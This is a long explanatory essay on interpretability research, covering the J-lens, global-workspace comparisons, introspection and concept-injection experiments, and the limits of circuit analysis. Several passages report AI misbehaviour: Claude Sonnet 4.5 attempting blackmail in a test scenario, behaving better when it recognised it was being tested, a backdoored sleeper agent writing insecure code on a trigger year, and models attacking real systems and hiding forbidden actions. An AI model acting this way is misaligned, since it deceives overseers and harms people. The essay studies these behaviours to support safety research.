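Many tasks do not depend on the J-space even when the relevant word is in it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Sonnet then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish, although the swap had relabelled the surrounding text as French.

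The character count is similar. While Sonnet wrapped lines at the right width, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and a swap that would have changed counts in the forties to the sixties did not change the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The curve that Gurnee's earlier study found in Haiku and the words in the J-space may thus describe the same quantity, used for different purposes. A researcher using only the J-lens would have missed the count during line wrapping.

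In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position over a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest band, Sonnet did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and extracting answers from a passage. Its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero. It fell below the level of the smaller Haiku 4.5 on translation, summaries, sonnets and trivia questions. The removal hurt its performance on mathematics problems much less when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results in its activations.

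Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks a model can still do without the J-space as automatic and the others as flexible, but the boundary is unclear. Anthropic's summary lists recalling simple facts among the things that do not need the J-space, yet removing it damaged performance on trivia questions but not on multiple-choice questions, many of which also test facts. The researchers suggest that an automatic task could be defined as one the model can do without the J-space. That would make "the J-space is for flexible tasks" true by definition, and they acknowledge that they cannot yet predict which tasks will need it.

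Suppressing selected words can also change what a model does. In the blackmail scenario, the J-lens listed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the researchers removed the vectors for such words from Sonnet 4.5, blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 runs, and the share of runs in which Sonnet wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Sonnet then usually reasoned from text that lacked this remark, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise in blackmail came from the missing remark and how much from the missing internal state.

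### The comparison with a global workspace

The paper's title refers to a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to this theory, the brain consists of many specialised processors that work in parallel without our awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that all the processors can read. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop a neural version of the theory, in which being conscious of something is just having it in the workspace, and there is nothing further to explain.

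The J-space has several properties that the theory suggests looking for. The model can report the J-space's contents, bring a concept into it on request, and use one representation for many purposes. The model's weights are also suited to spreading these contents. Feed-forward layers amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, and a small group of attention heads copies them from one position to another.

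Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the finding a landmark but list many differences:

- **Recurrence:** Loops between brain areas sustain the contents of the human workspace. A transformer has no such loops within a single pass, although its own output becomes part of its next input.
- **Capacity:** People can hold three or four items in mind, and the J-space holds about 25 vectors.
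- **Anatomy:** The theory predicts dedicated neurons with long connections, while the J-space uses the same units as everything else.
- **Self:** Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations.

The difference in capacity may be smaller than it looks, because several vectors can express one idea. When Sonnet read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the J-space at any time across all the middle layers, with one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of animals, the J-space soon contained nearly all 80 animals on the list, including those it had not yet read.

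Dehaene and Naccache also wanted evidence of ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing way a stimulus enters human awareness. Gurnee and colleagues then tested for this by blending the input vectors of two countries in varying proportions. In early layers the activation followed the proportions smoothly, but from about 38% of the way through the network it jumped to one country or the other. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel finds this unimpressive. He argues in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* (2026) that a model has to settle on an interpretation somewhere, so an ambiguous input was bound to show a change.

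Another test that came from the exchange is more persuasive. The researchers gave Claude a passage about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and asked it to name either the country or a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier J-space layers barely affected Claude's ability to name France, but when asked for a different country, it mistakenly named France about five times as often. Psychologists use the same contrast to separate deliberate control from habit. This result was also easier to predict wrongly than the general resemblances, because many other patterns were possible.

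Hoel's main objection is that the method is circular. If researchers pick out representations by their effect on speech, and then count availability for speech as a sign of a workspace, no result could count against the theory. This objection is strong against conclusions about consciousness, but weaker against the claim that the model reasons with these representations, since the spider swap could have failed. Hoel also cites an outside analysis of open models that did not find the sharp division into early, middle and late layers seen in Sonnet 4.5. He cautions that it was not an exact replication, but Gurnee and colleagues themselves report that the division is more gradual in some models.

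Butlin, Shiller and colleagues separate three claims in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The least demanding is that some representations are specially available for report and reasoning, and they consider the evidence for it strong. The second is that these representations form one unified stream with shared mechanisms. They find the evidence for this only suggestive, because different J-lens vectors might owe their influence to unrelated mechanisms. The full theory also requires separate specialised modules, which nobody has shown in Claude. Nanda is similarly convinced that the model has a working memory for intermediate results, but offers no firm opinion on whether it resembles a global workspace. Describing a model's reasoning requires only the working memory, whether or not it is a global workspace.

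### Where the list of words falls short

The J-lens can list only single tokens. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine. If a concept has no short name, its representation may be spread thinly over many tokens or not appear at all. Gurnee and colleagues describe methods for constructing vectors for longer phrases but expect better methods to be developed.

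The way engineers divide text into tokens therefore affects what researchers can see. Qwen's vocabulary contains whole Chinese phrases as single tokens, including one for "what does this mean". Nanda's team found such phrases in the J-lens when Qwen read ambiguous sentences, and early experiments suggest that the phrases affect how Qwen interprets those sentences. An English-language vocabulary has no single token for that question, so researchers could miss a similar state in another model.

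A list also leaves out how its items are related, such as the fact that "eight" is the number of "legs" a "spider" has. McCoy and colleagues' fillers and roles address this problem, but a researcher has to propose the roles.

Noise is easier to reduce. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented an improved version of the lens, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. Some positions in the text give very noisy Jacobians, which spoil the average. The J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group, and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. It still uses a single matrix per layer. In their tests, which they present as preliminary, it found the intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably. Reducing the noise does not add words that the vocabulary lacks.

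The method takes little enough compute for others to check it. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, offers ready-made J-lenses for 36 open models. Its developers found that swaps in smaller models easily overshoot and work best when limited to a few layers.

### Asking a model about an injected concept

Besides reading words with the J-lens, researchers have asked models to report on their own activations. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He added the vector for a concept to a model's activations, told the model that he might have injected a thought, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) says that models detected and described the injection "at least sometimes". The best model, Claude Opus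 4.1, succeeded in about 20% of trials when the vector was added at the most favourable layer and strength, and it almost never reported an injected thought when there was none.

A rate of 20% is low, but lucky guesses cannot explain it, since the model could have named any concept. The model also had to say that it noticed something before it named the concept, so it is less likely to have inferred the concept from its own earlier words.

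Gurnee and colleagues used an easier version, in which they began the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, so the model only had to name it. It named the injected concept in 54% of trials. This rate is not comparable with Lindsey's 20%, because the model did not have to detect the thought first. With nothing injected, the most likely answer was "elephant". When they switched off the 1% of attention heads that best copy J-space contents between positions, the success rate fell to 9%, while switching off random heads did not lower it. These heads are therefore part of the route from the injected concept to the report.

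In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), Hahami, Jain and Sinha tested how robust the ability is. With Lindsey's wording, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a far smaller model than Claude, also named the concept in 20% of trials. Its performance collapsed when they made the question multiple choice or asked in different words whether there was an injection. A person who could see their own thought should find multiple choice easier. Yet the same model could sort injections into four levels of strength with up to 70% accuracy, compared with 25% by guessing. Some information about the injection evidently reaches the answer, but the model can use it only in certain ways.

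Hoel suspects that better controls would leave little that counts as introspection. Even on a more generous reading, the experiments test a model's reports about a vector that a researcher has inserted into the network. They do not show that a model can describe its ordinary processing, and Haiku clearly failed to do so when it said it had carried the 1 to add 36 and 59.

### Coining words for machine concepts

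If a model represents something for which people have no word, neither the J-lens nor the model's own report will name it well. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue that people and machines have different concepts, so interpretability is partly a problem of communication, and that people usually solve such problems by coining words. A useful new word is general enough to apply in many situations and specific enough to be informative. People could use it to teach a model a concept they care about, or to name one that the model uses.

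The argument from different concepts is plausible. Researchers misunderstood a neuron in InceptionV1 for years because they described it with the words available, as a detector of cats and cars. But Cammarata's better description, a sharp V shape that opens outwards, also uses ordinary words. A phrase is clumsier than a name, but it can introduce a concept to someone who has never met it. So the example supports coining a word for convenience, but leaves open whether any machine concept is impossible to describe in existing words.

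A researcher can add a word to a model by adding one token to its vocabulary and giving that token its own vector. Training adjusts only that vector, using requests that contain the new word and replies that have the desired property. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim used this technique to create one word that controls the length of replies and another that makes repeated replies more varied.

They extended this work with Oyvind Tafjord in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). New words could make a model flatter the user or give wrong answers, and a model could learn several words together. The researchers then asked the model what its new words meant, and it described the one for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". They checked such a description by putting it into a request in place of the new word and measuring whether the replies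 changed in the same way.

This test is better than judging whether a description sounds right, but it measures the description's effect on the model, not on a reader. The researchers found "machine-only synonyms", words that have a similar effect on the model although people see no connection between them. For example, the model offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced very short answers, and asking for a "lack" answer did shorten its replies. "Lack" therefore passes the test, but a person given it as a definition would learn nothing about the length of replies.

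Most of the words in these experiments also stand for properties that the researchers chose and could already describe, such as brevity. This let them measure success, but it means the experiments mainly demonstrate a new way to control a model. They provide little evidence about concepts that only the model has.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A study of chess comes closer to that case. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, including Kim, searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that human players might not know.

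Researchers compared AlphaZero's activations along its preferred line of play with those along worse lines, and searched for vectors with few non-zero entries that scored the preferred line higher. Such a vector might represent a plan. They kept only concepts that were teachable and novel. A concept was teachable if a weaker version of AlphaZero chose better moves in new positions after training on examples of it. They judged a concept novel if AlphaZero's own games accounted for its vector better than human games did.

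Four top grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions, and they could not have done so by remembering the moves they had just seen. With only four players, though, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from learning the concepts and how much from getting used to AlphaZero's general style.

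The grandmasters learned concepts from examples, without names or verbal definitions. Hewitt and colleagues' models responded correctly to new words, but a person might still get the meaning of those words wrong. A word is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for teaching people a machine concept, though it can help those who already grasp the concept discuss it and ask the model for it.

The grandmasters could find more of the right moves, but this does not imply that they could say what the moves had in common or why AlphaZero favoured them. Finding the moves may be enough for chess players, but an auditor who has to explain why a model refused a loan would need more.

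An experiment could measure what the word itself adds. Researchers would train a new word on a property that the model uses and people do not recognise. One group of people would see examples labelled with the word, a second would see the same examples without it, and a third would see only the model's definition of the word. All three would then predict how the model treats new cases. If the first two groups did equally well, people would be learning from the examples rather than the word. If the third group did no better than chance, even though the definition still controlled the model, the word would let people control the model without understanding the property.

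## Testing a description and choosing between rivals

A word that lets people control a model without understanding it is a good description by one standard and a poor one by another. Researchers mainly use five standards:

- **Faithfulness:** the description matches the computation that produced the behaviour. For a circuit, researchers usually switch off everything outside it and check whether the output stays the same.
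- **Completeness:** the description includes everything the model uses for the behaviour, including any backups. Researchers remove the same component from the circuit and from the whole network, and check whether both change in the same way.
- **Minimality:** the description contains nothing superfluous, so removing any part of the circuit breaks the behaviour.
- **Prediction of new cases:** the description is right about inputs and interventions that played no part in finding it.
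- **Brevity:** the description is short, counting the exceptions it needs.

These standards can conflict even in a tiny network. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), the input is 0 or 1, two neurons called A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Three circuits reproduce the output:

| Circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal | Right when someone forces A or B to 1 |
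|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B alone | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

If the input is 0 and a researcher sets B to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only A predicts 0. A researcher who prefers the smallest faithful circuit would reject the larger circuit, which is the only one that predicts the new cases correctly. Simplicity also gives no reason to choose A over B, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

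### Counting the exceptions

Brevity alone would favour a rule that is short and wrong. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, prevents this by charging for mistakes:

$$\text{total length}=L(\text{rule})+L(\text{data}\mid\text{rule})$$

The second term is the length of whatever we must add to the rule to recover the data exactly. Suppose we want to record a model's answers to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Eight bits are enough for an answer up to 255, so a table in a fixed order takes 80,000 bits. Alternatively, we can write "add the two numbers", which we might encode in 500 bits, and list the sums the model gets wrong. Each exception takes 14 bits to identify the problem and 8 for the model's answer. With the accuracies that Kantamneni and Tegmark measured, the totals are:

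| Description | Rule | Listed answers | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table, any model | 0 | 10,000 × 8 | 80,000 |
| "Add", Llama3.1-8B (98.0% right) | 500 | 200 × 22 | 4,900 |
| "Add", GPT-J (80.5% right) | 500 | 1,950 × 22 | 43,400 |

The rule is a shorter description than the table as long as the model makes fewer than about 3,600 mistakes. A longer rule is worthwhile if it removes enough exceptions. If adding 1,000 bits to the rule let it predict half of GPT-J's mistakes exactly, the addition would save about 21,000 bits.

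The 500 bits depend on the language in which we write the rule. This hardly matters when the totals differ by tens of thousands of bits, but it can change which description we choose when the totals are close. A more serious limitation is that "add" describes only the answers. The three earlier accounts of addition concern how models reach those answers, so to compare such accounts we must also count wrong predictions about activations and interventions. The method taught in schools gives the right sums, but as an account of Haiku it would then need a long list of exceptions.

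The same accounting can help choose the size of a sparse autoencoder. A larger dictionary may describe an activation with fewer features, but naming each feature takes more bits (17 in a dictionary of 131,000 entries, compared with 12 in one of 4,000).

### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

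Researchers can test an interpretability method by applying it to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects cases in which standard methods, including probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and causal abstraction, still found plausible explanations. Causal abstraction can fit any algorithm to a network if the map between them is flexible enough.

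Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. Each autoencoder had 64 features per activation dimension, with 32 active at a time. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B described each feature, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated it.

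For the largest Pythia model, the scores from the trained and random versions overlapped. They fell to nearly chance only in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared. This suggests that the scores overlapped because an ordinary random network still starts from the same vector whenever a word appears, so an autoencoder can find features that are easy to describe, such as one for the word "tasks". In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of words, while those in the random copies mostly stayed tied to one word or a few. The average score does not reflect this difference, so Heap and colleagues do not claim that features from trained models are meaningless. In the smallest model, the random copies also scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

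The autoencoder can be partly random too. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on real language models but fixed some of the weights at random values, or kept each feature's direction close to a random starting point. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 when a few features had to identify a concept, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 when researchers used features to make targeted edits. The comparison is less damning for the version that kept directions close to their starting points, because it required a cosine similarity of only 0.8 or more, so up to 36% of a direction's squared length could still be learned.

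Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features were known. They built the activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variance. Three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common, and the best recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features that produced them.

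A probe can do better than guessing by using information that was already in the network's input, so it should also be compared with probes on random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an experiment in which probes on BERT, a language model from 2018, classified sentences from film reviews as positive or not. Probes on every layer did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The words of a review already indicate its sentiment, and some of that information remains after the text passes through a random network. When the probes identified parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only those on the middle layers clearly did better than probes on the random copies.

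### Many circuits and no fast way to find the best

Several explanations can also fit the same trained network. Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour exactly, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms passed every interchange intervention, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network equally well. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, many incompatible circuits remained even after the researchers required both faithfulness and minimality.

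Different algorithms can fit the same network. For example, a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 might check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it might look separately for "only the first" and "only the second". Both procedures always give the same answers, and a small network may have too few internal states to distinguish them. Larger networks could have fewer rival descriptions, because their parts must serve many tasks at once, or more, because they have more parts. Nobody can settle this by repeating the full count on a larger network, since even 300 neurons have $2^{300}$ subsets, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

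In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether a cleverer search could avoid checking all the subsets. They proved that many circuit-discovery questions are NP-hard for multi-layer feed-forward networks, which resemble the feed-forward parts of a transformer. No method can answer such a question quickly for every network unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

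| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does some circuit of at most a given size reproduce the output on one input? | NP-complete |
| Does some circuit of at most a given size reproduce it on all inputs? | Complete for a class thought to be harder than NP |
| How many circuits of at most a given size reproduce it on one input? | As hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem |
| Which small set of neurons changes the output when removed? | NP-hard |
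| Which neurons respond to one list of inputs and not to another? | Fast |
| Which circuit reproduces the output on one input and has at least one neuron it cannot lose? | Fast |

The difficulty remains even when the network is shallow, or when a circuit close to the smallest is good enough. The gap between one input and all inputs may help explain why circuits that look faithful on a test set often fail on other inputs.

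The last question in the table is easy because we can remove neurons one at a time in any order. The whole network gives the right output, so if the empty one does not, the output must change at some step. The circuit just before that step works and needs the neuron removed next, but it may still contain many unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular automatic methods, which also remove one component at a time, are better suited to this easier problem than to finding minimal circuits.

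All these results concern the worst case. Trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far points the other way. Researchers can also translate the one-input questions into a standard logic problem that existing programs often handle well in practice. Even so, a researcher who reports a "minimal circuit" in a large model has probably not ruled out that a smaller part would be enough.

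### Statistical and causal remedies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, much as a pollster treats the result of a survey. Researchers should state which questions an explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider and how they score a wrong answer. The error of an explanation $e$ is then an average over questions:

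$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D\big(N(q),\,e(q)\big)\big]$$

Here $N(q)$ is what the network does in case $q$, $e(q)$ is what the explanation predicts, and $D$ measures the difference. A case can be an ordinary input or an intervention. If several explanations tie for the lowest error, researchers should report them all. For the two-neuron network, testing outputs alone supports only the statement that either neuron is enough. Adding interventions that force a neuron to 1 leaves a single explanation.

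Researchers should also repeat the analysis on $B$ random versions of the network and calculate

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random versions that score at least as well}}{B+1}$$

If all 20 random versions score lower than the real network, $p$ is 1/21, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. The test is practical even for large models because it requires no retraining. It helps rule out explanations that also fit random networks, but it can't be used to choose between two explanations that both fit the trained network better than the random ones. The researcher also still decides which questions count and could choose ones that favour a preferred explanation, though stating the choice lets others see it.

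Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to match each claim to the kind of causal evidence it needs. They use Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which has three levels, and illustrate it with a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Level | Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | A probe predicts refusals from activations | The layer contains information about refusal |
| Intervention | Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal on the prompts tested |
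| Counterfactual | The researcher establishes what would have happened on one particular prompt with a different activation | The change would have made the model refuse that prompt |

By this standard, a label that predicts when a dictionary feature is active supports only a claim of association. Ablating a circuit supports a claim about the effect of that ablation, but does not show that the behaviour depends on that circuit alone. Counterfactual claims are easier to test in networks than in people, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, while a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Generalising from that prompt to others is harder and requires an account of the mechanism.

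Hu and colleagues describe how to get from an experiment to such an account. Researchers should treat their choice of unit as a hypothesis and check whether a description at a neighbouring level also explains the behaviour. They should then show that the model uses the information, and determine what each part does with it and how the parts depend on one another. Finally, they should repeat the analysis under other conditions to see which parts of the description remain stable.

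Work on zebra finches illustrates why interventions need such careful interpretation. Suddenly silencing one brain area disrupts a bird's song, but birds with permanent damage to the same area soon recover. The sudden silencing also disturbed other circuits, which made the area look more essential than it was. In a language model, ablation can also make a part look less important than it is, because a backup compensates for its removal. The proposed steps would help researchers notice such problems, but they include no rule for how many experiments are enough.

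### One correct description or several

Some researchers accept several descriptions of one network. Marr's cash register, for example, can be described as both adding numbers and turning gears. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect a similar division of labour. They compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and their own proposed theory, which would predict broad statistics of training, to physics. Accepting both is easy in this case because a theory of how networks learn and a circuit for addition answer different questions.

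Others hold that a network runs one particular algorithm, so if several fit the evidence, nobody has yet found the right one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favours judging explanations by their usefulness but does not reject this view. It points out that anyone who wants the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose choosing between explanations by simplicity and similar virtues. This can rule out some candidates but, as with neurons A and B, may still leave more than one.

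Anyone who claims that two descriptions are both correct must show that both score well, that they are compatible, ideally by deriving one from the other, and that they agree about every intervention both cover. The three accounts of addition come fairly close to meeting this standard, because they mostly describe different parts of one process. The circuits "A alone" and "B alone" fail it, because they give conflicting predictions about the effect of forcing A to 1. They are rivals at the same level of description, and further experiments show that both are incomplete.

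Those who believe in a single correct description need an experiment that eliminates every rival but one. They must also show that the experiment eliminated the rivals, rather than a restriction imposed in advance, such as allowing only rotations. And they have to say at which level the description is unique. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay much the same through training and across model sizes even when the components that implement it change. They also cite a study in which separately trained autoencoders found different features but much the same subspaces. In such cases, a search for the one correct list of components or features may fail even though a more abstract description is still correct.

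The remaining ambiguity matters more for some uses than for others. If two descriptions make the same predictions for every possible input and intervention, choosing between them may matter no more than choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If they differ only on unfamiliar prompts, someone who just wants to steer the model on familiar ones can use either. An auditor looking for a hidden mechanism has to find out which is right, because the input that triggers the mechanism may be one where the descriptions differ.

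## How far the methods reach in the largest models

Researchers have compared rival descriptions of tiny networks more thoroughly than those of any commercial model. Barez and colleagues use "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. Some critics think nobody will ever close the gap because, in their view, large models have no readable description to find.

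### The argument that no readable description exists

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording gave an early version of the argument in *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019). Fewer than a hundred lines of code can train a network to recognise objects, and that code is far easier to understand than the trained network, whose millions of weights hold what it has learned about many kinds of object. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that years of research into mechanisms have failed to give insight into how AI systems behave, and they blame a flawed foundational assumption in the field.

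Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A large model owes its skill to a vast number of small regularities, such as facts, idioms and exceptions to rules.
2. A faithful account of the model must contain those regularities.
3. An account that people can read must be short.
4. So no account of the model is both faithful and readable.

The claim, in terms of description length, is that any general rule would still need an enormous list of exceptions. A rough calculation for Llama-3.1-70B, which has about 2.3 million neurons, shows the scale. If each neuron had a perfect twenty-word label, someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would finish the labels in a little over a year. But the neurons form about 2.6 trillion pairs. If only one pair in ten thousand interacted in a way that needed a twenty-word description, reading those descriptions at the same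 pace would take about 120 years.

Each premise is open to challenge. A faithful account may not need to contain every regularity, for example. We can predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature, volume and number of molecules without knowing where any molecule is. *The limited upside of interpretability* is pessimistic about fine-grained data because the most efficient way to predict a complex agent is usually to run it in its environment, but it concedes that coarse-grained models have a realistic chance of making robust predictions in unfamiliar situations. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, also argue for studying the functional organisation of a whole system, as biologists do, because explaining it piece by piece does not show how the pieces work together.

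The comparison with a gas is limited, though, because gas laws work when the differences between molecules average out, whereas a single regularity in a model can matter a great deal. For the sleeper agent described earlier, the summary "This model writes secure code" would be accurate on every prompt except those that give the year as 2024. Studying the training code instead of the network has the same problem, since the same code can produce a sleeper agent or an ordinary model, depending on the training data.

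A description of a model's reasoning doesn't have to be short enough for a person to read in full, because AI agents can search a long one for the parts that bear on a question. Agents already write descriptions of neurons, and Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) reports that they can now carry out some investigations for researchers. But the researcher then has to trust a summary by another model that nobody fully understands. Researchers can check such a summary by having the agent predict the results of new interventions, but this is little help with behaviour that nobody knows how to trigger.

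The regularities may also be better organised than the argument assumes. Cammarata says that a larger network splits a general neuron into more specific ones, so a reader could stop at whatever level of detail a question needs. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. But the number of neurons needed to explain one token grows with model size. And testingthewaters points out that outsiders cannot know whether the findings apply to the laboratories' own models, whose architectures are not public.

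The argument therefore rules out a complete account that one person could read. It does not rule out short, true answers to particular questions, such as why a model refused a request, because most of the regularities play no part in any one refusal.

### Two laboratories change course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to a similar view through its own research. In December 2025 it announced that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering and would work on practical problems that matter for the safety of future, more general AI. The team was disappointed with the progress of the more ambitious work, including its own. It had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders' reconstruction and sparsity scores without learning whether better scores made the autoencoders more useful. Tests on practical tasks were more informative. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*,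 Nanda says that the autoencoders did well at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, but did worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

The team's main example is the testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations on a prompt about being tested and on one about talking to a real user, then subtracted that direction while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than this one pair of prompts.

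This result was useful because the tests had stopped working and steering partly repaired them. The 8% figure is less reliable because it depends on the choice of steering vector. According to Google DeepMind, several vectors stopped Sonnet from mentioning that it was being tested but did not lead to blackmail. A vector can also cause bad behaviour as a side effect.

Google DeepMind now recommends that researchers judge their work by a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's models that resembles one they expect to face later. For example, one group can train a hidden goal into a model and ask another group to find it. Google DeepMind also recommends trying the simplest methods first, even if they don't involve the model's internals. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody could have foreseen the uses of the most important breakthroughs, and asked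 readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. The objection has some force if a whole field adopts the policy, but less if one team does. Google DeepMind's team calls full reverse-engineering one bet among several and says it cannot rule out success. Nanda seems more pessimistic. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

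Anthropic's team had spent longer pursuing the ambitious goal, a complete account of a model's mechanisms, by decomposing models into components and describing how these interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year, towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The complete account has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving easier. The safety work has also become more urgent, because Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Models also seem to be putting less of their reasoning into words.

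The team now focuses on detecting misalignment that a model does not express and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does basic research, at several levels of abstraction, on how models think and how they generalise from training.

These decisions show where two well-resourced teams expect their work to be most useful, but not that full understanding is impossible. Google DeepMind made its decision before the 2026 results on neurons, and Goodfire has drawn the opposite conclusion from them. But Anthropic published its update after those results and still prioritized nearer-term work.

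### Explaining thousands of steps

An attribution graph explains how a model chose one token. Models now often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and agents also run programs, read the results and continue from there. Google DeepMind gives this as one reason it thinks near-complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach.

Even rare errors would add up over a long task. Suppose a method explained a single step correctly 99% of the time, and its errors were independent. It would explain 100 steps in a row correctly only 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps less than once in 20,000 attempts. In real tasks, a method doesn't have to explain every step correctly, because many tokens make no difference to the outcome, but researchers then have to find out which ones do.

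Random sampling also makes it hard to trace reasoning from one step to the next. At each step, the software usually draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives "So" a probability of 0.70 and "Wait" 0.30, and a small change to an activation shifts these to 0.68 and 0.32. The drawn token usually stays the same, but when it changes, the rest of the text may go in another direction, and the two runs no longer have matching positions between which to patch. Attribution graphs and the J-lens follow gradual changes through the network, whereas a drawn token switches abruptly from one option to another. Researchers can generate many continuations from each version and compare how they end, but this takes a lot of compute and yields an average effect rather than a mechanism.

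When an agent uses tools, part of the process happens outside the network. Activations can help explain how the agent interpreted an error message, but not why the program failed.

One solution is to describe the reasoning in larger units. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin did this in a project supervised by Google DeepMind researchers. They compared a model trained to reason at length with the base model it came from, measuring how much the two models' predictions differed at each token of the reasoning model's text. Large differences were rare, and most came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model reconsiders a step. After "Wait", the base model could continue fairly well without help.

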